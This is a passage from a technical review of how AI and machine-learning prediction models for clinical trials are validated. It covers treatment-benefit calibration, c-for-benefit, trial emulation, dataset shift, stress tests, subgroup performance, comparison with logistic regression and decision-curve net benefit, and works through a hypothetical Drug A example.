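| Lowest | 0 points | 15% | 11% | 4 points (−0.2 to 8.2) |
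| All | 6 points | 22.5% | 16.5% | 6 points (3.6 to 8.4) |

The model predicts the average effect exactly and puts the quarters in the right order. But it predicts a 12-point gap between the highest and lowest quarters, and the observed gap is 4 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 10.8. The data are therefore compatible with no variation in the effect, but not with as much variation as the model predicts. If the sponsor withheld the drug from the 1,000 people in the lowest quarter because the model predicted no benefit, an estimated 40 more of them would go into hospital.

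The table also suggests a simpler explanation of the pattern. Drug A cuts the risk of admission by about a quarter in every row, so people at higher risk gain more in absolute terms. A model that predicted only the risk of admission on placebo might have ranked participants just as well.

Calibration for benefit measures whether predicted treatment effects are too extreme or too moderate, as the calibration slope does for ordinary risks. A straight line through the four pairs of predicted and observed reductions has a slope of 0.35, where 1 is ideal, so differences in benefit between patients are only about a third as large as predicted. Hoogland and colleagues avoid arbitrary groups by fitting the slope to individual participants' outcomes on the log-odds scale, using an estimate of each person's risk under the other treatment. The result therefore also depends on the model that estimates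 this risk. In the alteplase trial, the slope for the regression that let the treatment effect vary between patients was 0.48 or 0.90, depending on how they corrected for testing the model on its own development data. In simulations, such corrections reduced the bias but made the estimates more variable, so Hoogland and colleagues recommend testing on independent data.

The c-for-benefit adapts the area under the ROC curve to treatment effects. An analyst pairs each treated participant with a similar one on placebo. A pair's observed benefit is +1 if only the placebo participant went into hospital, −1 if only the treated one did, and 0 otherwise. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the pair with the greater observed benefit also had the greater predicted benefit. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

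C-for-benefit scores tend to be low even for a correct ranking, because one pair's outcomes are mostly luck. If everyone in a quarter of the Drug A table had the same predicted benefit, the score would be about 0.52.

Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) raise more serious objections in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination*. They show that the best possible predictor can score below chance, which is 0.5. In their hypothetical example, surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumours and harms 25%, and it helps 68% of those with high-grade tumours and harms 14%. The average benefit is larger for high-grade tumours (0.54 against 0.49), so the best predictor ranks those patients first, but it scores 0.491. The statistic also depends on how each patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related, which an ordinary trial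 can't reveal.

The score also depends on how analysts pair participants. They may match them on their characteristics or on their predicted benefit. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, the two methods usually gave scores within 0.05 of each other but sometimes differed by almost 0.25. Even a difference of 0.05 is larger than the margin by which the Drug A model beat chance. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* makes the related criticism that the quantity the statistic estimates isn't clearly defined.

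Rank-weighted average treatment effects avoid matching. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from a curve:

TOC(*u*) = average effect in the top-ranked fraction *u* − average effect in everyone.

For Drug A, the value is 2 points for the top quarter (8 − 6), 1.5 for the top half, 0.7 for the top three quarters and 0 for everyone. The area under the curve summarizes the ranking's performance, and the mean of these four values, about 1.0 point, approximates it. A ranking unrelated to benefit would have an area of zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.8, which includes zero, so the ranking may be worthless. Another summary, the Qini coefficient, multiplies each value by *u* before averaging. This gives less weight to the top of the ranking, so the unweighted area is better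 at detecting a drug that helps a few people a great deal.

The method works for any ranking, including a doctor's rule of thumb or a simple risk score, as long as nobody used the test data to build it. The method ignores the size of the predictions, so the sponsor still needs to check calibration.

### The case for these models and the evidence against it

A trial's average result can hide the fact that a drug helps some patients greatly and others not at all. Van der Schaar and colleagues argue that causal models could screen thousands of variables, including data from failed trials, for characteristics that change a drug's effect. The next trial could then recruit the patients most likely to benefit. They give the hypothetical example of a blood-pressure drug that works especially well in people who also have mild kidney disease. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite real applications,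 such as a study that used causal survival forests, a machine-learning method, to estimate how the effect of aldosterone antagonists varied among patients in a heart-failure trial. These uses require estimates of the average effect in groups of similar patients, not the effect on any one person. Doctors already choose treatments by such averages, and a model could define the groups more finely.

The statisticians mainly object that differences in effect are much harder to estimate than the average effect, so flexible methods easily fit noise. The hypothetical Drug A trial estimates the average effect well with 4,000 people, but it would need about 24,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap between the highest and lowest quarters.

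Results from trials of that size are discouraging. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after stroke, an international one with 19,435 patients and another with 21,106. In each trial, they fitted the models to two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. In the training data, patients with a predicted benefit did better on aspirin and those with predicted harm did worse, but this pattern disappeared in the test data. For death or dependency at six months in the international trial, a pair of random forests, one for each arm, had a c-for-benefit of 0.972 in training and 0.491 in testing. The models also failed when trained on one trial and tested on the other.

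The low c-for-benefit scores are weak evidence on their own because the statistic is flawed, but the methods also failed when observed effects were compared by predicted benefit. Aspirin's effect may hardly vary with the characteristics that the trials recorded. If so, the methods had little lasting pattern to find, but they were still wrong to predict one. Chen and colleagues also simulated trials of 20,000 patients in which the effect did vary. Simple logistic models recovered the variation when their form matched the process that generated the data, but nobody knows the right form in advance in a real trial. Causal forests, a popular and more flexible method, did poorly.

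Results have also been disappointing so far in blood-pressure treatment, the field van der Schaar and colleagues used for their example. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested rankings of patients in two large trials, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, and found no significant evidence that the treatment effect varied with them. The same method found clear variation in a large trial of online advertisements, so it can detect differences when they are large enough. The disagreement is therefore partly a medical one, about whether drug effects often vary strongly with patient characteristics that trials measure, beyond what baseline risk already explains.

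### Reproducing known trials from health records

Developers can also apply a causal model to routine health records and check whether the model reproduces a trial's result. The best-known example is SyncTwin, a digital-twin method that van der Schaar helped develop. Both versions of the nine-part framework cite SyncTwin as evidence that digital twins can recreate trial results.

In *SyncTwin*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the Heart Protection Study, which randomised 20,536 people to a statin or placebo. They used English general-practice records of 125,784 people who met the trial's entry criteria. A neural network condenses each patient's history before treatment into a short list of numbers. For each treated patient, the program then finds a weighted average of untreated patients whose numbers match, typically about 15 people. This average is the "synthetic twin",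 and the difference between the patient's later cholesterol and the twin's is the estimated effect.

SyncTwin estimated that LDL cholesterol fell by 1.25 mmol/L on average, almost identical to the 1.26 found in the Heart Protection Study. Two other machine-learning methods estimated 0.72 and 0.83 from the same records. Without the trial, nobody could have told which estimate was right, and a sponsor testing a new drug has no such trial to consult. The trial's results were also public long before SyncTwin existed, and a match on one laboratory value is little evidence that the method can estimate effects on outcomes such as death.

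A broader programme, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 trials using three American insurance-claims databases. In a target trial emulation, researchers copy a trial's entry criteria, treatments and outcome as closely as the records allow. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations* explains that the programme chose trials that seemed feasible to copy. The correlation between the trials' effects and the emulations' was 0.82.

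Agreement was weaker in a less selected group of trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE.

| Comparisons | Number | Correlation of effects | No significant difference between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 106 | 0.58 | 84 (79%) |
| Closer copies of the trial's design | 62 | 0.83 | 54 (87%) |
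| The rest | 44 | – | 30 (68%) |

The last column reports a lenient test. If a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80 (a 20% lower rate of events) and the emulation found 1.20 (a 20% higher rate), they would still "agree" if the logarithm of each ratio had a standard error of 0.15. If both methods estimated the same effect without bias, about 95% of comparisons should pass, and even the closer copies pass somewhat less often than that. On average, the emulations' ratios were only 3% lower than the trials', partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Emulations tended to underestimate treatment effects on blood clots and overestimate them on respiratory outcomes.

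Cancer trials are particularly hard to emulate. *Target trial emulation in oncology*, a 2026 review, found that only 9 of 21 emulations both reached the same statistical conclusion as the trial and had an estimate within the trial's confidence interval. Across a slightly larger set of studies, researchers could apply only 40% of the trials' entry criteria. Most of the emulations in these reviews didn't use digital twins, but a twin built from the same records would have the same gaps.

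Analysts who know a trial's result can also favour choices that reproduce it, even unintentionally. Only 17 of the 49 studies in Wang and colleagues' review had publicly registered their protocols. Predicting the result of a trial that hasn't reported yet is a stronger test. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* took a step towards this by comparing its emulation of SURPASS-CVOT, a trial of tirzepatide, with the trial's findings once they became available.

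Even perfect agreement on the average effect wouldn't validate predictions for individuals. In the Drug A table, the sponsor could swap the predictions for the highest and lowest quarters, and the average would still be exactly 6 points, although the model would recommend the drug to the wrong people. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't quantitatively evaluate SyncTwin's estimates of individual effects, because the trial didn't report any individual effects. As a partial check, they measure how closely each twin matches its patient's cholesterol before treatment. The median gap was 0.24 mmol/L, compared with 0.76 between two randomly chosen people. A poor match is a good reason to reject an estimate, but other changes that coincide with treatment can distort an estimate even when the match is close. If a patient started a statin and a strict diet in the same week, SyncTwin's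 estimate of the statin's effect would include the effect of the diet.

### Exploring subgroups and making claims to regulators

A model that finds promising subgroups can be useful even if many of them are false leads, provided a later trial tests them before anyone relies on them. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept flexible methods and varied data sources for such exploration. For claims meant to support a regulator's decision, they call for a plan fixed in advance, strict control of false discoveries and, in many cases, a prospective test.

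Each additional subgroup test adds another chance of a false finding. If Drug A works equally well in everyone and the sponsor runs 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Requiring a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20) in each test lowers that chance to about 5%, but also makes real differences harder to detect. A machine-learning model may in effect search thousands of subgroups, too many to list, so the same correction can't be applied. The sponsor can instead lock the model, specify a single test of its ranking, and run that test on participants whose data weren't used in development.

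The plan also has to specify which claim the test supports. In the top half of the Drug A ranking, the drug reduces admissions by 7.5 points, with a confidence interval from 3.8 to 11.2. That is good evidence that the drug works in those patients, but not that the model identifies the patients who benefit most. To test the second claim, the sponsor has to compare the two halves. The difference in benefit between them is 3 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 7.9. If the sponsor had enrolled only the top half, the trial could have succeeded without providing any evidence about whether the other patients would have benefited.

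## Robustness across trials, sites, patients and missing data

A model that passes validation on records from an earlier trial still has to work in the next trial, which may enrol different people at different hospitals. Dataset shift, which the FDA's draft calls data drift, is any difference between the data developers used and the data the model receives in use.

Trials create such shifts in many ways. A sponsor may loosen the eligibility criteria and so enrol older or sicker people, or add countries where patients take other medicines. New sites may have different scanners, or laboratories whose readings run slightly higher. Standard care may improve between one trial and the next. A new drug can also change how predictors relate to outcomes. For example, raised liver enzymes may predict a reaction to a drug that the liver breaks down, but not to one that the kidneys clear. Van Calster,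 Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one good external test can't settle whether a model works, because populations and measurement procedures vary and change over time.

### Which measures each shift harms

Suppose a simplified Drug A model uses only liver enzymes to predict the risk of a reaction. It predicts a 1% risk if they are normal and 17% if they are raised, and both figures were correct in the earlier trial. The table shows how the model performs in three possible new trials of 2,000 people.

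| Trial | Normal / raised enzymes | Reactions predicted | Reactions observed | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial | 1,500 / 500 | 100 | 100 | 0.82 |
| Stricter entry criteria | 1,900 / 100 | 36 | 36 | 0.71 |
| Higher dose doubles every risk | 1,500 / 500 | 100 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Preventive medicine cuts the 17% risk to 1% | 1,500 / 500 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 |

Stricter entry criteria change only the inputs. Every predicted risk is still correct, but the area under the curve falls because fewer participants have risks that differ much from the rest. If everyone with raised enzymes stays in hospital, sensitivity falls from 85% to 47%, although the people sent home still have a 1% risk. A higher dose changes the relation between inputs and outcome by the same factor for everyone, so calibration fails but the ranking is preserved. The preventive medicine changes that relation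 for only one group, so both calibration and ranking fail.

A change in outcome frequency alone is more typical of diagnosis. Suppose a second model estimates the probability that a rash is a drug reaction. If drug reactions become rarer, the model still distinguishes them from other rashes as well as before, but its probabilities are too high, just as the Drug A model's positive predictive value fell when fewer people reacted.

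*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives a general rule for how a different mix of patients affects a model's performance. Discrimination depends on how the inputs are distributed among people with and without the outcome, while calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs among people with given inputs. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, so a different mix of patients changes its discrimination but not its calibration. A diagnostic model usually infers a cause from its effects, so a different mix changes its calibration but not its discrimination. The rule doesn't apply in either case if the link between cause and effect itself changes.

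Van Amsterdam tested the theory by comparing the original and later areas under the curve of 342 cardiovascular models. Discrimination varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as predicted, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so the comparison is weak. The theory still helps in interpreting results. A prognostic model can have a lower area under the curve at a new site without being faulty, but worse calibration should be investigated. If neither measure changes, the new patients probably resembled the old ones, which made the test easy.

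### Designs for external validation

External validation tests a model on data from another trial, site or period. The designs below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, starting with a random split, which isn't external.

1. Random split: developers hold back a random share of one trial's participants. The split can reveal overfitting but hardly any dataset shift.
2. Later period: developers train the model on earlier participants and test it on later ones. This can reveal gradual changes in care or recruitment.
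3. Left-out site: developers train on every hospital but one, test on that one, and repeat the process for each hospital. This can reveal dependence on local equipment and habits, although all the sites follow one protocol.
4. Left-out trial: developers do the same with whole trials, so the protocol, entry criteria and period may all change at once.
5. Independent group: researchers who had no part in building the model test it, unaltered, on their own data. They also make their own decisions about cleaning the data and what to report.

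The order isn't strict, since data from a later period, after a major change in treatment, may be a harder test than data from a neighbouring hospital. The hardest test isn't always the most relevant. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends validating on new data that represent the model's intended population, with the same variables and outcome definition.

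Models vary widely in how well they perform on new regions, trials and patients. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* reports that a model's area under the curve fell by less than 2% on average when it was tested on regions left out of its training. By contrast, an AI model that reads spinal X-rays failed in a second trial. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* describes models that had reached up to 90% accuracy on one group of people at high risk of psychosis. On an earlier group, they still beat chance but weren't accurate enough for clinical use.

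*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) covers 1,063 studies and reports an average area under the curve of 0.86, both overall and among the 241 studies that tested their models externally or on data from a later period. The matching averages don't show that any one model kept its accuracy on new data, because those 241 studies tested different models from the rest. Only two of the 1,063 studies were devoted purely to testing an existing model.

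### Predicting performance at the next site

Even after many external tests, a model can perform unexpectedly in a new setting. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina. In its first external test, the area under the curve was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more tests, the average was 0.69, and its interval (0.63 to 0.76) was entirely below the first one.

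The second interval describes the average over all settings. A hospital about to adopt the model needs a prediction interval for its own setting, which also allows for differences between settings:

average ± 1.96 × √(*s*² + τ²),

where *s* is the standard error of the average and τ is the standard deviation of the true values between settings. For CRUSADE, *s* was about 0.033 and τ was 0.09, and the prediction interval ran from 0.50, which is useless, to 0.89, which is very good. Further tests would shrink *s* but not τ.

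Across 469 cardiovascular models with 1,603 external tests, τ averaged about 0.055. About half of the models had only one external test, which is too few to estimate τ. Standard methods then set τ to zero, which makes the interval much too narrow. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend borrowing a value from similar models. The early Drug A test found an area of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.90 to 0.96). With a τ of 0.055, the lower limit for the next trial would be about 0.82. Zero variation is the least plausible assumption, although drug reactions may vary more or less between settings than heart disease does.

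Differences in care may explain part of the variation. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* pools 15 external tests, with areas under the curve from about 0.57 to 0.90. The average was 0.67 where patients could choose how much laxative solution to drink and 0.73 where everyone drank three litres, though the confidence intervals overlap.

### The Chekroud study and later work

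*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, by Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (*Science*, January 2024), is the best-known test across trials. It used five international trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with placebo in people with schizophrenia. The trials enrolled 1,962 people aged 12 to 81 at 194 sites between 2004 and 2009. One trial enrolled teenagers, one older adults, one people in their first episode, and two adults with chronic illness. The team registered the design of its study in advance.

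The models used 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. The main method was elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors. The team analysed the 1,513 people who had a four-week result. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 0.50 by chance.

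| How the team tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

In cross-validation, developers divide a trial's patients into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. At this step, before any model was tested on a new trial, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.60. This drop was two thirds of the total and is due to overfitting. The score fell further, to 0.54, when the models were tested on a different trial. The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with a second method,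 random forests.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data, or outcomes may depend on context. A model can't learn the effect of context from a single trial, because features such as the recruitment procedure are the same for everyone in it.

In a direct reply, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue for a simpler explanation, that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. They kept 33 (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug or placebo) and mixed patients from 18 trials at random, so that differences between trials couldn't explain a failure. With these 33 predictors, random forests reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of random numbers lowered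 this to 0.53, close to the 2024 result.

The team also combined five methods into one model, which scored 0.63 on patients held back from the 18 trials and 0.68 on three trials it was not trained on. Hieronymus and colleagues accept that differences between trials may still have played a part in the 2024 failure, and call their accuracy far from clinically useful. Their model may also rely partly on the trivial fact that patients who start close to the remission threshold are more likely to cross it.

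Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, also found that predictions could carry over to a different patient group. They built one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in their first episode, then tested each on the other group. In this external test, balanced accuracy for remission at three months fell from 69.0% to 63.5% for the first model and rose from 62.4% to 65.7% for the second. But the first model's expected calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.23. It overestimated the risk of not reaching remission, which is unsurprising because 30.5% of its development group reached remission, against 67.8% of the first-episode group. Models predicting a 25% reduction in symptoms failed the external test.

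The 2024 study is therefore still a good reason not to trust accuracy measured within one trial, but it is weaker evidence that differences between trials make prediction impossible. All three studies also exclude people without a final symptom score. These people made up about 31% of those randomised in the 18 trials, and nobody knows how well the models would have predicted their outcomes.

### Stress tests

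Real data from a new trial combine several shifts. In a stress test, the sponsor deliberately changes one thing and measures how much the model's output changes. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call for tests with missing, noisy or atypical inputs but don't describe how to run them.

Missing values are the easiest to simulate. Suppose the Drug A model misses 4 of 200 reactors when the data are complete. The sponsor then deletes a blood value for 200 of the 4,000 participants, the software fills each gap with the average, and the model rates half of the reactors with a filled-in value as low-risk.

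| Which values are missing | Reactors affected | Reactors missed in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| 200, at random | 10 | about 9 |
| 200, mostly from participants who were already unwell | 40 | about 23 |

The same number of missing values harms a model's performance far more when the gaps are related to the outcome. If the model passes a test with random gaps, the sponsor can conclude only that it tolerates accidental losses. A test of systematic gaps should imitate how values go missing in practice, for instance because nurses can't draw blood from dehydrated participants or because small hospitals don't offer a particular lab test.

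The Drug A plan avoids these misses by keeping anyone with a missing value in hospital, but missing data then makes the model less useful. If the model sends home 55% of participants with complete data, and 10% of all participants are missing a value at random, only 49.5% go home, which is less than the 50% the plan requires.

Deleting values from one set of patients also isolates the effect of missing data, which an ordinary external test can't do. *Clinical prediction models for diagnosis of COVID-19 among adult patients* reports an area under the curve of 0.78 for a model whose developers had found 0.85. The researchers lacked one input, the highest oxygen concentration given to the patient, and used a typical value for everyone. They suggest this as the reason for the drop, but their patients also differed from those used to develop the model.

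To test the effect of noise, the sponsor adds random errors as large as the laboratory's own, perhaps 5% of each value, and counts how many participants move across the cut-off. If few do, ordinary measurement error matters little. Outliers need a separate test because they usually come from mistakes. For example, a normal level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1 mg/dL, or about 88 µmol/L. If a site enters 1 where the model expects µmol/L, the participant's kidneys will look impossibly healthy. The software should reject such a value, and the test shows whether it does.

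The best way to test whether a change of equipment affects the model is to measure the same people with both the old and the new equipment. The sponsor can split each blood sample between the old and new laboratories, or scan volunteers on both machines, and compare the model's outputs. Any difference beyond ordinary repeat error then comes from the equipment. Blurring old scans by computer is cheaper but only shows how that kind of blur affects the model's output.

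Models that read clinical notes should also be tested on altered versions of those notes. The sponsor can replace "no history of heart failure" with "denies heart failure", add typing errors, or change the patient's sex where it is irrelevant. A clinician should confirm that these changes don't affect the correct answer. If the model's answers also stay the same, the model is consistent on these tests, but its answers may still be wrong.

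Many language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, because the software picks words partly at random. Suppose a model always rates 180 of the 200 reactors as high risk but rates each of the other 20 as low risk in one run out of five. It misses 4 reactors on average, which is the most the Drug A plan allows, but a single run has about a 37% chance of missing 5 or more and failing. A sponsor who ran the test three times and reported the best result would pass about 95% of the time. The plan should therefore specify the number of runs and how to combine them. For instance, it could require keeping a participant in hospital if any of five runs gives a high rating, and then checking how many people still go home.

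### Performance in subgroups

An overall result can hide poor performance in a particular group of patients. The FDA's draft warns that a model may perform worse in populations that are underrepresented in its development data. Sponsors should at least report results by sex, age, ethnicity and disease severity, but small groups give very uncertain answers. The Drug A test might produce these figures:

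| Group | Participants | Reactors | Missed | Miss rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% (0.8–5%) |
| Aged 75 or over | 400 | 20 | 1 | 5% (0.9–24%) |
| An ethnic group with 2% of participants | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0% (0–49%) |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many reactors in the group. Showing a miss rate below 5% by the plan's rule requires at least 59 reactors from the group, even if the model misses none. For a group that makes up 2% of participants, this would mean testing the model on about 59,000 people. A sponsor can instead enrol more people from that group, combine several trials, or keep the group's members in hospital until there is more evidence.

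Repeated splits of the data can make a subgroup difference look more certain than it is. For their model of established schizophrenia, Coutts and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 71.0% in 434 men and 63.3% in 160 women, with a p-value of 0.000003 for the difference. They calculated the p-value from 100 overlapping splits of the same patients, which aren't 100 independent samples. Assuming women reached remission as often as the whole group, a rough 95% confidence interval based on the number of patients puts the difference between −2 and 17 percentage points. The model may well be worse for women, but chance could also explain the gap.

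Results for ethnicity were similar, at 69.5% for White patients and 66.7% for all others, who were combined because the separate groups were too small to analyse. But when the team divided patients into quarters by the severity of their initial symptoms, balanced accuracy was between 50% and 62% in every quarter, below the overall 69%. Part of the model's success therefore seems to come from telling mildly ill patients from severely ill ones, which a doctor can do without the model.

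A fair model can't always perform equally across groups on every measure. In the liver-enzyme example, sensitivity was 85% in one trial and 47% in the other, although every predicted risk was correct in both. The same would happen with two ethnic groups if raised enzymes were common in one and rare in the other. The sponsor has to decide in advance which measure should be equal across groups. For a participant about to go home, the most relevant figure is probably the risk among people sent home, which is 1% in both groups.

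### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

Some errors are avoidable if the model gives no answer for patients unlike those it was trained on. The simplest check is a permitted range for each input, but it doesn't catch unusual combinations. A common measure that does is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where *x* holds the patient's values, μ the averages in the development data, and Σ the spread of the values and how they vary together. Suppose two liver enzymes have a correlation of 0.8. A participant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a *D*² of 2.5. One who is 1.5 above on the first and 1.5 below on the second has a *D*² of 22.5. If the values follow bell curves, only 1% of familiar participants exceed 9.2, so a limit there would flag the second person. For scans and text, developers can apply the same idea to the numbers that a neural network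 computes internally.

When the model abstains, the trial needs a default action, which for Drug A is a night in hospital. Suppose the check flags 200 of the 4,000 participants, including 2 of the 4 reactors whom the model would have missed. Of those 200, 120 would otherwise have gone home. Misses then fall from 4 to 2, and the share of participants sent home falls by 3 percentage points. The sponsor should report both figures. Reporting only the accuracy among the remaining participants would be misleading, because a model can improve it by abstaining on every difficult case.

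The check uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in how they relate to the outcome. When the preventive medicine cut the 17% risk to 1%, the participants' enzyme values looked the same as before. Following the model would have kept 500 people in hospital, with no warning that their predicted risks were wrong.

Stress tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the changes someone thought to try. A model that tolerates 5% missing values may fail at 30%, or when missing values coincide with a new laboratory. Ten possible faults, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. Sponsors can start with faults that occurred in earlier trials, but they will discover others only by monitoring the model in use.

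## Comparison with standard statistical methods and real control arms

An AI model can be accurate, well calibrated and robust but still unnecessary. If a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk, predicts reactions to Drug A equally well, the sponsor gains no safety by using an AI model that is harder to explain and check. The nine-part framework calls for a comparison with existing methods but gives no rules for it, and a sponsor can easily design one that favors its own model.

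### Rules for a fair comparison

The model should be compared with what the sponsor would otherwise use, so the comparators in the Drug A plan are a 24-hour stay for everyone and a cut-off on one blood value. A separate comparison, with a regression fitted to the same records, shows whether the sponsor needed machine learning to get these predictions.

The AI model and the standard statistical method need the same data for a fair comparison. If the AI model uses 200 laboratory values and the regression uses only age and sex, the AI model may score better because of the extra data rather than its method.

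The AI model and the regression also need equal tuning. Developers often try hundreds of settings for a neural network, then run a regression once with the software's defaults. A well-prepared regression can use curves instead of straight lines for age and laboratory values, and a method such as elastic net to limit overfitting. The cut-off also matters, because many programs label a patient high-risk only if the predicted risk exceeds 50%. Hardly any Drug A participants would reach that, so a regression left at this default would seem to miss nearly every reactor, however well it ranked participants by risk.

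Analysts should score both methods on the same patients and look at where they disagree. Suppose the Drug A model catches 90 of the 100 reactors in the early test and a regression catches 88. Both catch the same 85, the model alone catches 5, the regression alone catches 3, and both miss 7. Only the 8 reactors caught by just one method help show which is better. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur about 73% of the time, so this test gives no reason to prefer the AI model.

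### Machine learning against regression

The best-known review of such comparisons, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), is now mainly of historical interest. It collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in the area under the ROC curve was zero, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.03 either way for a typical model. Machine learning's apparent advantage came from the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, where it was ahead by enough to raise an area of 0.75 to 0.81. About four in five of the studies didn't assess calibration.

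Those studies appeared in 2016 and 2017. Half had no more than about 1,250 patients, and the machine-learning methods were mostly decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks. Developers now also have foundation models for tabular data. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it the development data and a new patient's values together, and it predicts the outcome without further training. Because the tables were artificial, it can't have memorised real trial participants, as a language model might have.

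In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN, a model they developed, on standard benchmark tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. The result is relevant because trial datasets are often this size, but most of the benchmark tables were unrelated to clinical trials.

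Researchers have begun to use the method on trial questions. *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals in a single-arm inflammatory bowel disease study* (2026) trained TabPFN, logistic regression and three tree-based methods on patients who took infliximab. It then used them to predict how patients on another drug, adalimumab, would have fared on infliximab. Adding artificial patients to the training data helped TabPFN less than the other methods, which fits with its extensive pretraining.

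Some recent clinical evidence favours machine learning. *From Prediction to Intervention*, a review of AI in cell therapies for blood cancers, cites a meta-analysis of models that predict treatment complications. Externally validated machine-learning models had an average area under the curve of 0.87, significantly better than standard regression. However, an average over many studies is weaker evidence than a paired test, unless each study ran both methods on the same patients. Simple methods were also competitive with newer ones in Chen and colleagues' simulated aspirin trials and in the CT Open tests.

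Flexible methods can improve most on regression when there are many patients and the inputs interact strongly, or when the inputs are images or text, which a regression can't use directly. A sponsor with a table of baseline values can't know beforehand whether its data are of that kind. Fitting a good regression takes little time compared with the rest of the validation, so sponsors rarely have a reason to leave it out.

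### Net benefit

The area under the curve doesn't show whether using a model is better than doing without one. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that does, because it puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

For Drug A, TP is the number of participants who stay in hospital and have a reaction, FP is the number who stay and don't have one, and *n* is the total number of participants. The threshold *t* is the risk of a reaction at which physicians would be equally willing to keep a participant in hospital or send them home. If *t* is 1%, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/99, so catching one reaction offsets 99 unnecessary nights in hospital. If *t* is 0.5%, it offsets 199.

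The table applies the formula to the early test on 2,000 participants. The results for the blood value are hypothetical.

| Policy | Reactors who stay | Non-reactors who stay | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 100 | 1,900 | 0.0404 | 0.0452 |
| Model's high and low ratings | 90 | 380 | 0.0431 | 0.0440 |
| Cut-off on one blood value | 88 | 420 | 0.0419 | 0.0429 |
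| Everyone goes home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 1% threshold, the model is the best of the four policies. Compared with keeping everyone, it misses 10 reactors and saves 1,520 nights, which are worth about 15 reactions (1,520 / 99). At 0.5%, the same nights are worth fewer than 8 reactions, so keeping everyone is better. The two policies break even at 152 nights per missed reaction, a threshold of about 0.65%.

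This assumes that the model's ratings stay fixed. If the model gives each person's risk as a percentage, the sponsor can move the cut-off along with the threshold. Keeping everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5% would catch 98 reactors and keep 902 non-reactors. The net benefit at that threshold would be 0.0467, which is higher than for keeping everyone. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with one line for each policy.

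Net benefit also reflects the harm from poor calibration. The sponsor could correct the early model's twofold error by doubling every prediction. If it did so and kept the 1% rule, 98 reactors and 902 non-reactors would stay, and net benefit at 1% would rise from 0.0431 to 0.0444.

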